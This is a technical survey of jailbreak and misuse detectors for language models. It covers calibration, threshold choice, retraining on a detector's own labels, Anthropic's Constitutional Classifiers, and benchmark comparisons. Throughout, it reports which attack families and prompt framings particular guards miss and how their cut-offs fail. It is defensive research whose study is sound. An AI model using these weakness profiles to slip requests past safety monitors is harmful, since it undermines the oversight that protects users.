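Liu and colleagues tested WildGuard on jailbreak prompts from GCG, AutoDAN and other attacks, and it had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. They present this as a sign of unreliable confidence, and the two figures also suggest that WildGuard was mostly underconfident. At that F1, at most 13.4% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. The other 21 points or more must come from underconfidence. WildGuard therefore seems to have caught many jailbreaks with scores not far above 0.5, and an operator who raised the cut-off to reduce false alarms could miss them.

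Guards that read responses gave different results depending on which model wrote the response. Liu and colleagues split the responses to jailbreaks by model. Three of the ten models are shown here.

| Guard | Llama-2: F1 | Llama-2: ECE | Vicuna: F1 | Vicuna: ECE | Starling: F1 | Starling: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4% | 10.5% | 64.0% | 28.0% | 66.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0% | 27.4% | 83.3% | 20.5% | 91.2% | 27.6% |
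| MD-Judge | 55.6% | 24.1% | 74.2% | 19.9% | 87.5% | 26.0% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 17.0% | 89.9% | 11.2% | 92.5% | 18.6% |

Some of the variation in F1 may reflect how often each model complied. Liu and colleagues suggest that training data also matters. Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own models, while WildGuard's training data came from a wider range of models and its F1 varied less. An operator who replaces the target model may therefore need to recheck the guard's cut-off.

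The prompt can affect a verdict that should depend only on the response. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of flagged responses by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 20.8 points for Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, showed no increase.

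### What temperature scaling changes

For a guard with two labels, temperature scaling amounts to dividing the difference between the logits by a positive constant $T$:

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)/T}}$$

Developers choose $T$ on labelled data. A value above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. Dividing the difference by a positive $T$ can't change its sign, so each score stays on the same side of 0.5.

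| Logit difference | Score, $T=1$ | Score, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

A cut-off of 0.5 flags the first two prompts both before and after scaling. A cut-off of 0.9 flags the first prompt before scaling and nothing afterwards. The operator would have to lower the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.75 to keep the same decisions after scaling.

Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. The average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and rose for MD-Judge from 11.4% to 14.5%. At a cut-off of 0.5, every guard missed the same attacks and raised the same false alarms as before.

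They also tried contextual calibration, which does change decisions. It gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and divides each label's probability by its probability for that empty input. With two labels, this amounts to replacing the 0.5 cut-off with the probability of "unsafe" that the guard gives the empty input. Llama Guard 3 gave a space a 9.5% probability of being unsafe, so its cut-off effectively fell to 0.095. WildGuard's fell to 0.005. WildGuard's ECE then dropped from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains safe prompts. These changes are consistent with WildGuard having started to flag almost everything.

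*UniGuard* (2026) adds a calibration objective to the guard's training. The guard refers a case to a person or a stronger model when its confidence falls below a tuned cut-off. This cut-off remained usable on new input formats, including ones for AI agents. A version trained without the calibration objective would have referred most cases, far more than the calibrated guard.

### An audit with paraphrases

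*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) examined five production classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. These prompts sound harmful, so the rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

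Punjabi then proposed setting a separate threshold for each prompt from the scores of its paraphrases. The standard form of such a test ranks the prompt's score $s$ among the scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$ of $m$ paraphrases:

$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{m+1}$$

With 19 paraphrases and a false-positive budget of 5%, a prompt must score higher than all 19 for the test to flag it. With a budget of 10%, the test still flags the prompt if at most one paraphrase scores as high or higher.

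The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the prompt and its paraphrases carries no information. If this holds, a benign prompt has the highest score of 20 at most 5% of the time, as with NegBLEURT Forest's rank rule. The assumption fails if paraphrasing itself shifts the scores. For example, a program that rewrites prompts in neutral language might remove words that raise the classifier's score, so the original would rank first too often. Punjabi found that benign prompts' ranks were unevenly spread for all five classifiers. Ties between scores can cause this, but exchangeability may also have held only approximately.

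| | Default thresholds | Paraphrase-based thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Benign content flagged | 5% to 92% | 11% to 23% |
| JailbreakBench attacks detected | 36% to 100% | 10% to 42% |

The original detection rates are therefore a poor measure of how well the classifiers separate attacks from benign prompts. A classifier that flags 92% of harmless paraphrases would catch most attacks even if it couldn't tell the two apart. After recalibration, four of the five classifiers detected only 10% to 14% of attacks, which was about the same as or lower than the rate at which they flagged benign content. The fifth, Llama Guard 4, still detected 42%.

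The low rates after recalibration may understate what the classifiers can do. Paraphrases of a harmful request are usually harmful too. If a classifier scores the original and its paraphrases at 0.99, the original doesn't stand out, so a test based on its rank lets it through, although a fixed threshold would catch it. Punjabi interprets the results as measuring whether a classifier responds consistently to paraphrases, which is a narrower question than how many attacks it would catch at a well-chosen fixed threshold.

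### Guards that reason before they answer

Some newer guards generate written reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one of these, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, with ResponseGuard, which produces a score directly. Both accept images as well as text. GuardReasoner-VL-3B generated about 238 tokens per verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one.

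Such scores leave almost no room to set a strict threshold. Suppose a guard gives 50 of 1,000 benign prompts a score of exactly 1. Any threshold below 1 then produces an FPR of at least 5%, and a threshold of 1 flags nothing. At an FPR of 1%, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall.

ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL were built on different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison by testing the same model, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned as a guard, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the guard caught 76.9% of unsafe text at a cut-off of 0.5, but its FPR was 15.3%. At a stricter cut-off that gave an FPR of 1%, it caught 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

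To see why, they stopped the model after each token of its reasoning and recorded the score. One safe prompt's score rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the model wrote. The average score for wrongly flagged prompts also rose towards 1. Some rise was inevitable because they chose prompts that ended above 0.5, but many ended close to 1, where a higher cut-off can't separate them from real attacks.

Instructions can partly offset this. Chegini and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as a guard without fine-tuning it. When they told it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its TPR on ToxicChat at a 1% FPR rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. The model still did better at strict cut-offs with its reasoning turned off.

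ResponseGuard's scores were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling, but its default cut-off still did not suit every use. When Na had it check responses after every sentence and stop any that scored 0.5 or higher, it stopped 95.0% of harmful responses before they finished, but also 28.5% of benign ones. The repeated checks probably contributed to these false alarms.

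### Ten guards on public and new prompts

A default cut-off can also work well on familiar benchmarks and badly on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or ordinary business. Young read each guard's written verdict and did not vary any threshold, so the results roughly reflect how the guards behave at a cut-off of 0.5.

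Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The gap is partly due to the mix of prompts, since about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything is therefore less accurate on the new set even if it detects the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the TPR on each set.

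| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Implied TPR, public | Implied TPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29% to 36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37% to 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19% to 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46% to 53% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard detected far fewer of the new attacks. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its detection rate hardly changed, so most or all of that drop comes from the mix of prompts.

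Young suggests that some guards may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The guards could also have learned dataset shortcuts like those Fomin studied. A lower cut-off might catch some of the missed attacks, but only ten of the new prompts are benign, too few to estimate how many false alarms it would add. Some of the attacks also look harmless out of context. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a database, and a guard that flagged it would probably flag many genuine questions.

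The instructions around a prompt can also affect a guard's verdict. Young tested five of the guards with seven instruction templates each. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. An operator who edits a guard's template may therefore change its operating point without changing the cut-off.

### OpenAI's default of 0.7

OpenAI Guardrails is a library that adds safety checks to applications. Its jailbreak check uses a general-purpose language model to judge a conversation and give a confidence between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* documentation recommends starting with a threshold of 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 to reduce false positives, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. It also says smaller judging models may need higher thresholds because their confidence is noisier. This implies that the right cut-off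 depends on the judging model, even when the instructions and the traffic stay the same.

OpenAI also publishes results for four judging models on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks.

| Judging model | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 s |
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.813 | 0% | 7.1 s |

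The default model can't keep its false positive rate (FPR) within a 1% budget at any useful threshold. At a true positive rate (TPR) of 90%, its precision is 96.8%, which implies an FPR of about 3%. At a TPR of 95%, precision falls to 50%, the same as if it flagged every conversation. The model therefore seems to have only one useful operating point, and moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 may change little. GPT-4.1's near-perfect result may partly reflect the test data, because GPT-4.1 also generated the benign conversations, while the attacks came from three other datasets.

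Models tend to use only a few values when they state their confidence in writing. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two models for the probability that an email was phishing. Across almost 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o gave 10. They set a threshold for Claude with a target FPR of 1%, but the measured rate was 4.0%. Temperature scaling changed no decisions. A threshold based on the ranks of 2,000 separate legitimate emails lowered the FPR to 0.8%, but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%.

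With GPT-4o, the same method reduced the FPR to 0.1% but also cut recall from 88.7% to 56.4%, because there was no score between the two operating points. Bista and colleagues then let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three per email. Compared with a single random answer, this raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, with an FPR of about 0.5% in both cases. An operator could do the same with a jailbreak check, but every conversation would then require three calls to the judging model.

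## Detectors maintained on one system's traffic

Most of the failures described so far appeared when someone moved a detector to a new model or dataset, or left it unchanged while the model changed. An operator that protects a single system rarely needs to move its detector. It can use signals that exist only inside its own model, set the threshold on its own users' prompts, and refit either when something changes. Model-specific tuning can then be an advantage, and the detector's failure elsewhere may not matter.

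This argument assumes that the operator can refit the detector before new attacks make it unreliable and can tell which new prompts are attacks. The second condition is harder to meet because nobody labels live traffic as it arrives.

### Ten months of dated prompts

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector can keep up with new jailbreaks without new human labels. They could not use a provider's own traffic because of privacy restrictions, so they built a substitute from public sources dated February to December 2023. It contains 19,650 benign prompts from WildChat and about 3,900 jailbreaks.

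About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable jailbreak templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to track each template's net votes $v_i$ (upvotes minus downvotes), and then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw imitated either a novice, who picks a well-known template, or an experienced user, who follows trends, with equal probability. The chance of drawing template $i$ was

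$$P(i) = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j}, \qquad \phi_i = \max(v_i, 0) \ \text{ or } \ \max\left(\frac{dv_i}{dt}, 0\right)$$

with the first weight for novices and the second for experienced users. Suppose one template has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while another has 50 and gains nine a day. A novice would pick the first 86% of the time, and an experienced user would pick the second 90% of the time.

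The other 900 jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites and have real dates. Piet and colleagues checked these by hand because many of the original labels were wrong. They then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

The simulated attacks use only 74 templates, so each appears about 40 times on average. Most attacks in a given week therefore repeat wording from earlier weeks with a new request. People do share jailbreaks this way, but the repeated wording makes the attacks easier to detect.

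### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The detector is a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, fine-tuned to classify prompts. It updates itself as follows.

1. The detector trains on the first month of prompts, with human labels.
2. It labels the next week's prompts.
3. Those prompts join the training data, with the detector's labels treated as correct.
4. A new detector trains on all the data so far and takes over for the following week.

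Piet and colleagues compared this method with a detector that never retrained and with one that retrained every week on true labels.

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% ± 2.0 | 95.8% ± 2.0 |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% ± 0.03 | 99.7% ± 0.03 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% ± 0.04 | 99.7% ± 0.06 |

The ranges are confidence intervals from ten runs with different random seeds. At an FPR of 0.1%, the frozen detector missed 14 times as many attacks as either retrained one, and its TPR had fallen to 94.5% by the last month. At an FPR of 1%, the advantage of retraining is less certain because the frozen detector's range includes 99.8%.

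The detector's own labels worked as well as true ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector still classified almost all of the following week's prompts correctly. Retraining weekly keeps the change between one detector and the next small. Weekly retraining may be more frequent than necessary, since monthly retraining gave the same TPR in the final month.

Piet and colleagues also tested Meta's ready-made PromptGuard, which caught 86.9% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Even the frozen detector did much better after one month of training on local data. PromptGuard is also far smaller and can read only 512 tokens at a time, so tuning doesn't explain the whole gap.

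The results may be somewhat optimistic for two reasons. Meta released Llama-3.2 in 2024, when these jailbreaks had been public for months, so its original training data could have included some of them. The comparison also holds the FPR fixed, whereas an operator would have to set a new threshold in advance for each retrained detector.

### How self-labelling goes wrong

A detector trained on its own labels can reinforce its own errors. Suppose it receives 100 prompts that use a new jailbreak template. If it catches 95, the next version trains on 95 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, and will probably catch the template more reliably. If it catches only 10, the next version trains on 90 prompts wrongly labeled benign, and may stop catching the template.

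The quality of the first detector therefore matters a lot. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, self-labelling could no longer reach an FPR of 0.1%. They reported the TPRs for this experiment at higher FPRs.

| Retraining after one week of human labels | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.3% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, own labels | 97.5% | 97.3% |
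| Monthly, own labels | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Every two months, own labels | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Every two months, true labels | 99.7% | 99.6% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, every detector retrained on its own labels did slightly worse than the one that never retrained. These are single runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but the gap between retraining on self-assigned labels and retraining on true labels is consistent.

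Attempts to save computing time had a similar effect. With a full month of human labels, Piet and colleagues tried retraining on only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain. The TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. Uncertain prompts are useful when a person labels them, but a detector is most likely to mislabel them. TinyLlama, a smaller model, reached 99.7% with true labels but only 94.6% with its own. An operator with a small model or little starting data would probably have to keep paying people to label prompts.

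### Testing what a prompt does

Self-labelling works worst on attacks unlike any in the training data. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on suffixes generated by GCG and AutoDAN, which do not appear in their dataset. It caught 12% of GCG prompts and 9% of AutoDAN prompts. If these prompts had arrived in live traffic, about nine in ten would have entered the training data labelled as benign.

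Their second detector, active monitoring, tests for the effect of a jailbreak instead of its wording. It examines a prompt only if the target model's response appears harmful. GPT-4o-mini then separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request. The monitor combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B. It flags the original prompt if the responses contain at least five types of harm.

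The monitor counts types of harm because a model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one. All ten responses would then be harmful but contain the same type of harm, so the monitor would not classify a single harmful story as a reusable jailbreak.

At an FPR of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful responses in the main dataset. It did worse than the self-labelled detector on that dataset but much better on the unfamiliar attacks, catching 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. The GCG and AutoDAN prompts include attacks that failed, which the monitor isn't designed to catch.

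Using both detectors raised the TPR on the main dataset from 99.8% to 99.9% and the FPR from 1% to 1.1%. The gain in TPR comes from very few prompts. The published percentages are consistent with the first detector missing seven attacks, of which four succeeded and the monitor caught three.

Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could review the monitor's flags and add confirmed attacks to the first detector's training data. They advise against automating this because the monitor has a higher false positive rate. The monitor is also partly model-specific. They chose the ten requests by testing them on Mistral and Vicuna, so the monitor could miss a jailbreak that works on the operator's model but not on Mistral.

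### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, maintains detectors for a much larger service. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models fine-tuned to recognise requests and answers that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another model generates the training examples using a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the constitution, so Anthropic can change what the classifiers cover by editing the list and retraining them.

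In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because they put robustness first. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%. Besides resetting the thresholds, they lengthened the list of permitted topics and varied the training data, so the thresholds explain only part of the improvement.

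Sharma and colleagues describe the choice of thresholds in most detail for a version that covers only chemical weapons and has one classifier for prompts and one for answers. They tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair with the highest TPR on their jailbreaks, subject to three limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the FPR on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points to the FPR on OR-Bench, and the FPR on single WildChat prompts could not exceed 5%.

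With these thresholds, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement describes this increase as not statistically significant. Running the model took 23.7% more compute.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later designs.

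| Design | Model guarded | Compute, relative to first design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

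Anthropic set the thresholds for the first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Both designs refused less than that on production traffic, so WildChat was a cautious choice of calibration data. Their refusal rates on production traffic differed by a factor of almost two, perhaps partly because they guarded different models. Thresholds set on Dolly's curated prompts had the opposite problem and exceeded their target rate.

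The paper contrasts the last design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that drop can't come from the new design, since the older design refused only 0.073% after it got new thresholds and training. The new design's larger gain is in compute. Anthropic puts the additional compute at about 1%, which fits the table, because 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is about 0.8%.

Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack each design. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the first design and one in about 198,000 attempts on the last. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because a single finding is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is higher than the first design's measured rate of 0.019.

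Much of the saving in compute comes from model-specific tuning. The probe reads hidden states that Claude has already computed, which a text-only detector can't do, so it adds almost no computation, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second classifier. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaging their scores worked better than either alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's scores than a second text classifier's were.

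Every model guarded in these tests is a Claude model. Google's Gemma 3 appears only in an estimate of how much compute a probe would need. Unlike the probe, the text classifiers could read prompts and answers from another company's model, but these results don't show how well they would work on them.

### Refitting after deployment

Some users can face a much higher refusal rate than the average. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry, and the later probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. A service that refuses one request in 2,000 overall could still refuse a chemist often.

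An operator that sees such complaints can refit the detector. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update for Claude Fable 5, which hands some biology questions to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced these handovers by about 85%. A reduction this large suggests that the original detector had been flagging many harmless questions since release.

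*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second source of labels at Anthropic. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation was harmful. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at an FPR of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it does not account for harmful conversations that both missed. An FPR of 1% would be too high for blocking at this scale, but human reviewers can use the assessments to choose which conversations to read, and Anthropic has used them to improve its other classifiers.

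The assessor changes whenever the model does, so Anthropic doesn't have to train a separate detector for each release. It would still have to recheck the false positive rate each time.

### What upkeep requires

Few operators have Anthropic's resources. For the 2025 prototype alone, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for jailbreaks, estimated that they spent about 4,700 hours looking, and paid $95,000 in rewards. It also runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones miss, and exempts some users from real-time classification. Someone has to review the offline results and decide who qualifies for an exemption.

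Piet and colleagues' method takes less compute, and they fine-tuned their detector on a single GPU. But it needs a month of labelled prompts to start, and it keeps every prompt for later retraining, so the compute needed for retraining and the store of private conversations both grow each week. Even Anthropic used contractors' text instead of users' conversations for the benign training examples in its 2025 classifiers.

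A small deployer may be unable to refit some parts at all. If it reaches its model through a remote interface, it can't train a probe on the hidden states. If it buys a detector as a service, it may be able to change only the threshold, and a strict threshold takes a lot of traffic to set. With $n$ benign conversations and a budget $a$, about $na$ of them score above the threshold, and chance typically moves the realised FPR by a fraction of about

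$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{na}}$$

Keeping this error to about 10% requires 10,000 benign conversations for a false-positive budget of 1%, and 200,000 for a budget of 0.05%, the rate that Anthropic's latest design achieves. A deployer with 200 conversations a day would need 50 days to collect 10,000 and about two years and nine months to collect 200,000. By then, its users or its model would probably have changed.

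The deployer would also have to remove attacks from the sample, since they push the threshold up, as Shire and Kim found. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, a sample of 200,000 contains 200 attacks, twice the number of false alarms that a 0.05% limit allows. A reviewer could correct this by reading only the highest-scoring conversations, perhaps 300 of the 200,000. This would take a few days and require permission to read some of the most sensitive conversations on the service.

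## Comparing detectors that their authors tuned differently

An operator choosing a detector often starts from a published table that ranks several of them. The ranking can change if developers or evaluators pick a different threshold for any detector, or if the share of attacks in the test set changes.

### How the share of attacks changes a ranking

Suppose detector A catches 95% of attacks and flags 10% of benign prompts, while detector B catches 88% and flags 1%. If attacks make up a share $p$ of the test prompts, a detector's accuracy is

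$$p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

| Share of attacks | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 89.1% |

Neither detector has changed, but A leads whenever attacks make up more than about 56% of the prompts. An evaluator who uses many jailbreaks and few benign prompts will therefore tend to favour detectors that flag many prompts. The accuracy figures in the NegBLEURT Forest test had the same weakness.

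A's lead on the last row also depends on its looser threshold. If both detectors' scores follow bell curves of equal width, B would catch 98.7% of attacks at an FPR of 10%, compared with 95% for A. At an FPR of 1%, A would catch only 73%, compared with 88% for B. B would therefore do better at both FPRs, which the accuracy table doesn't show. Comparing true-positive rates at the same FPR is called comparison at matched operating points, or at matched FPR.

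### Nine detectors on two target models

Wang and colleagues, whose survey sorts detectors by when they act, also tested nine detectors in 13 configurations. The nine include SmoothLLM, GradSafe and WildGuard, all described earlier, as well as Gradient Cuff, which uses gradients, and GuardReasoner, a guard that generates reasoning before its answer. They tested the detectors on nine attacks, ranging from human-written prompts to multi-turn conversations, with Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B as the target models.

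They measured security by the pass rate, which is the share of attacks that the detector lets through, and the attack success rate, which is the share that also produce a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o. They measured efficiency by added delay and GPU memory, and utility by the false positive rate on AlpacaEval and on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench.

One comparison of jailbreak detectors set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in JailbreakBench, much as Jain and colleagues had done with AdvBench. It gives no threshold for GradSafe or Gradient Cuff, and it did not tune the detectors to a common false positive rate. On OR-Bench, one version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a judge, flagged 22.1% of benign prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it read only the prompt and less than 5% when it also read the response.

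| Detector | Llama-3: pass rate | Llama-3: attack success | Vicuna: pass rate | Vicuna: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – | 64.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 95.8% | 23.9% | 89.3% | 57.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 59.6% | 34.3% |
| GradSafe | 64.0% | 22.4% | 99.5% | 63.9% |
| Gradient Cuff | 26.9% | 14.8% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
| WildGuard, reading prompts | 35.2% | 14.3% | 35.2% | 18.5% |
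| GuardReasoner, reading prompts | 28.0% | 13.5% | 27.4% | 15.6% |

The attack success rate depends on the target model's own refusals as well as on the detector. Prompt Guard let through about 60% of attacks on both Llama-3 and Vicuna, but twice as many succeeded on Vicuna. The perplexity filter stopped almost no attacks, yet it would look passable in a table that reported only attack success on Llama-3.

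GradSafe's decline on Vicuna is a failure of the detector itself. In one attack set, Llama-3 and Vicuna received the same 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet. Llama Guard, which was given only the prompt text here, missed 56.3% of them in both tests. GradSafe missed 59.9% on Llama-3 and 99.4% on Vicuna. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to Vicuna's weaker safety training. A new threshold might recover some of the loss, since Tehabsim and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.806 for GradSafe on a smaller Vicuna.

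Pass rates are not comparable between detectors that read prompts and those that read responses. When Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner read responses, their pass rates equal their attack success rates on every attack, so an attack that the target model refused seems to count as stopped. By that rule, a detector that flagged nothing would have a pass rate of about 24% on Llama-3. Llama Guard's 22.5% when reading responses is hardly better than that, even though it is far lower than its 70.4% when reading prompts.

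No detector led on every measure. GuardReasoner had the lowest attack success rate but used the most memory and was among the slowest. Wang and colleagues rescaled each of five measures so that the best detector scored 1 and the worst 0, then averaged them. Prompt Guard came first, although it missed 94% of prompts from each of two automated attacks on Llama-3. The version of GuardReasoner that reads prompts came last, behind the perplexity filter. Two of the five measures are delay and memory. If the average included only the other three (attack success, pass rate and false positive rate), Prompt Guard would drop to seventh and the version of GuardReasoner that reads responses would come first.

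### Six filters and ten attacks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten attacks against seven target models and checked the results with six filters. They started from 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a benign prompt on the same topic, and mostly kept the filters' official settings.

GradSafe caught 8% of AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-3.1, 73% of those aimed at Mistral and 78% of those aimed at Vicuna. Xin and colleagues computed GradSafe's gradients on Llama-2 throughout, with the official threshold of 0.25, so the cause differs from the one in Wang and colleagues' test. AutoDAN writes new prompts for each target, and some of them happened to be easier for GradSafe to detect. A detector's measured TPR can therefore change with the target model even if the detector doesn't use that model.

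Xin and colleagues report that GradSafe underperforms in nearly half the cases, and they attribute this to its reliance on the reply "Sure". It caught more than 90% of prompts from one attack, AdvPrompter, and almost none from another, CodeChameleon. Its average detection rate therefore depends on how many prompts each attack family contributes to the test set, just as accuracy depends on the share of attacks in the set.

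They also ran the filters on the original prompts, with no jailbreak added.

| Filter | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 95% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 93% |
| o3, a general model from OpenAI | 99% | 14% | 93% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 86% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 70% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Half of these prompts are harmful. If only one in a thousand were, the OpenAI service would rise from fourth place to first, with an accuracy of about 95%, and o3's accuracy would drop to 86%.

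Prompt Guard flagged every benign prompt, so its detection of nearly all jailbreaks in the main test is weak evidence that it can recognise them. Wang and colleagues' rescaled scores imply that the same classifier flagged only about 2% to 5% of OR-Bench prompts. Part of the gap may come from how each group turned the classifier's output into a decision. Prompt Guard gives separate probabilities for "jailbreak", "prompt injection" and "benign". Xin and colleagues added the first two and flagged any prompt whose total exceeded 0.99. Wang and colleagues don't specify their rule, and one that used only the jailbreak probability could give a very different FPR.

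Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. An operator could not get that protection by running all six filters together, because Prompt Guard would also block all the benign prompts.

### General language models as judges

o3 was not trained as a detector. Xin and colleagues simply asked it whether a text described harmful behaviour. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested whether this approach beats specialised detectors. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful and a third benign, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Six general models received a short instruction to answer 0 for benign or 1 for harmful.

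The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to the TPR on jailbreaks, a quarter to the TPR on plain harmful requests, and half to the share of plain benign prompts that the detector lets through.

| System | Type | TPR, jailbreaks | TPR, plain requests | FPR | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
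| DeepSeek V3 | General | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | General | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

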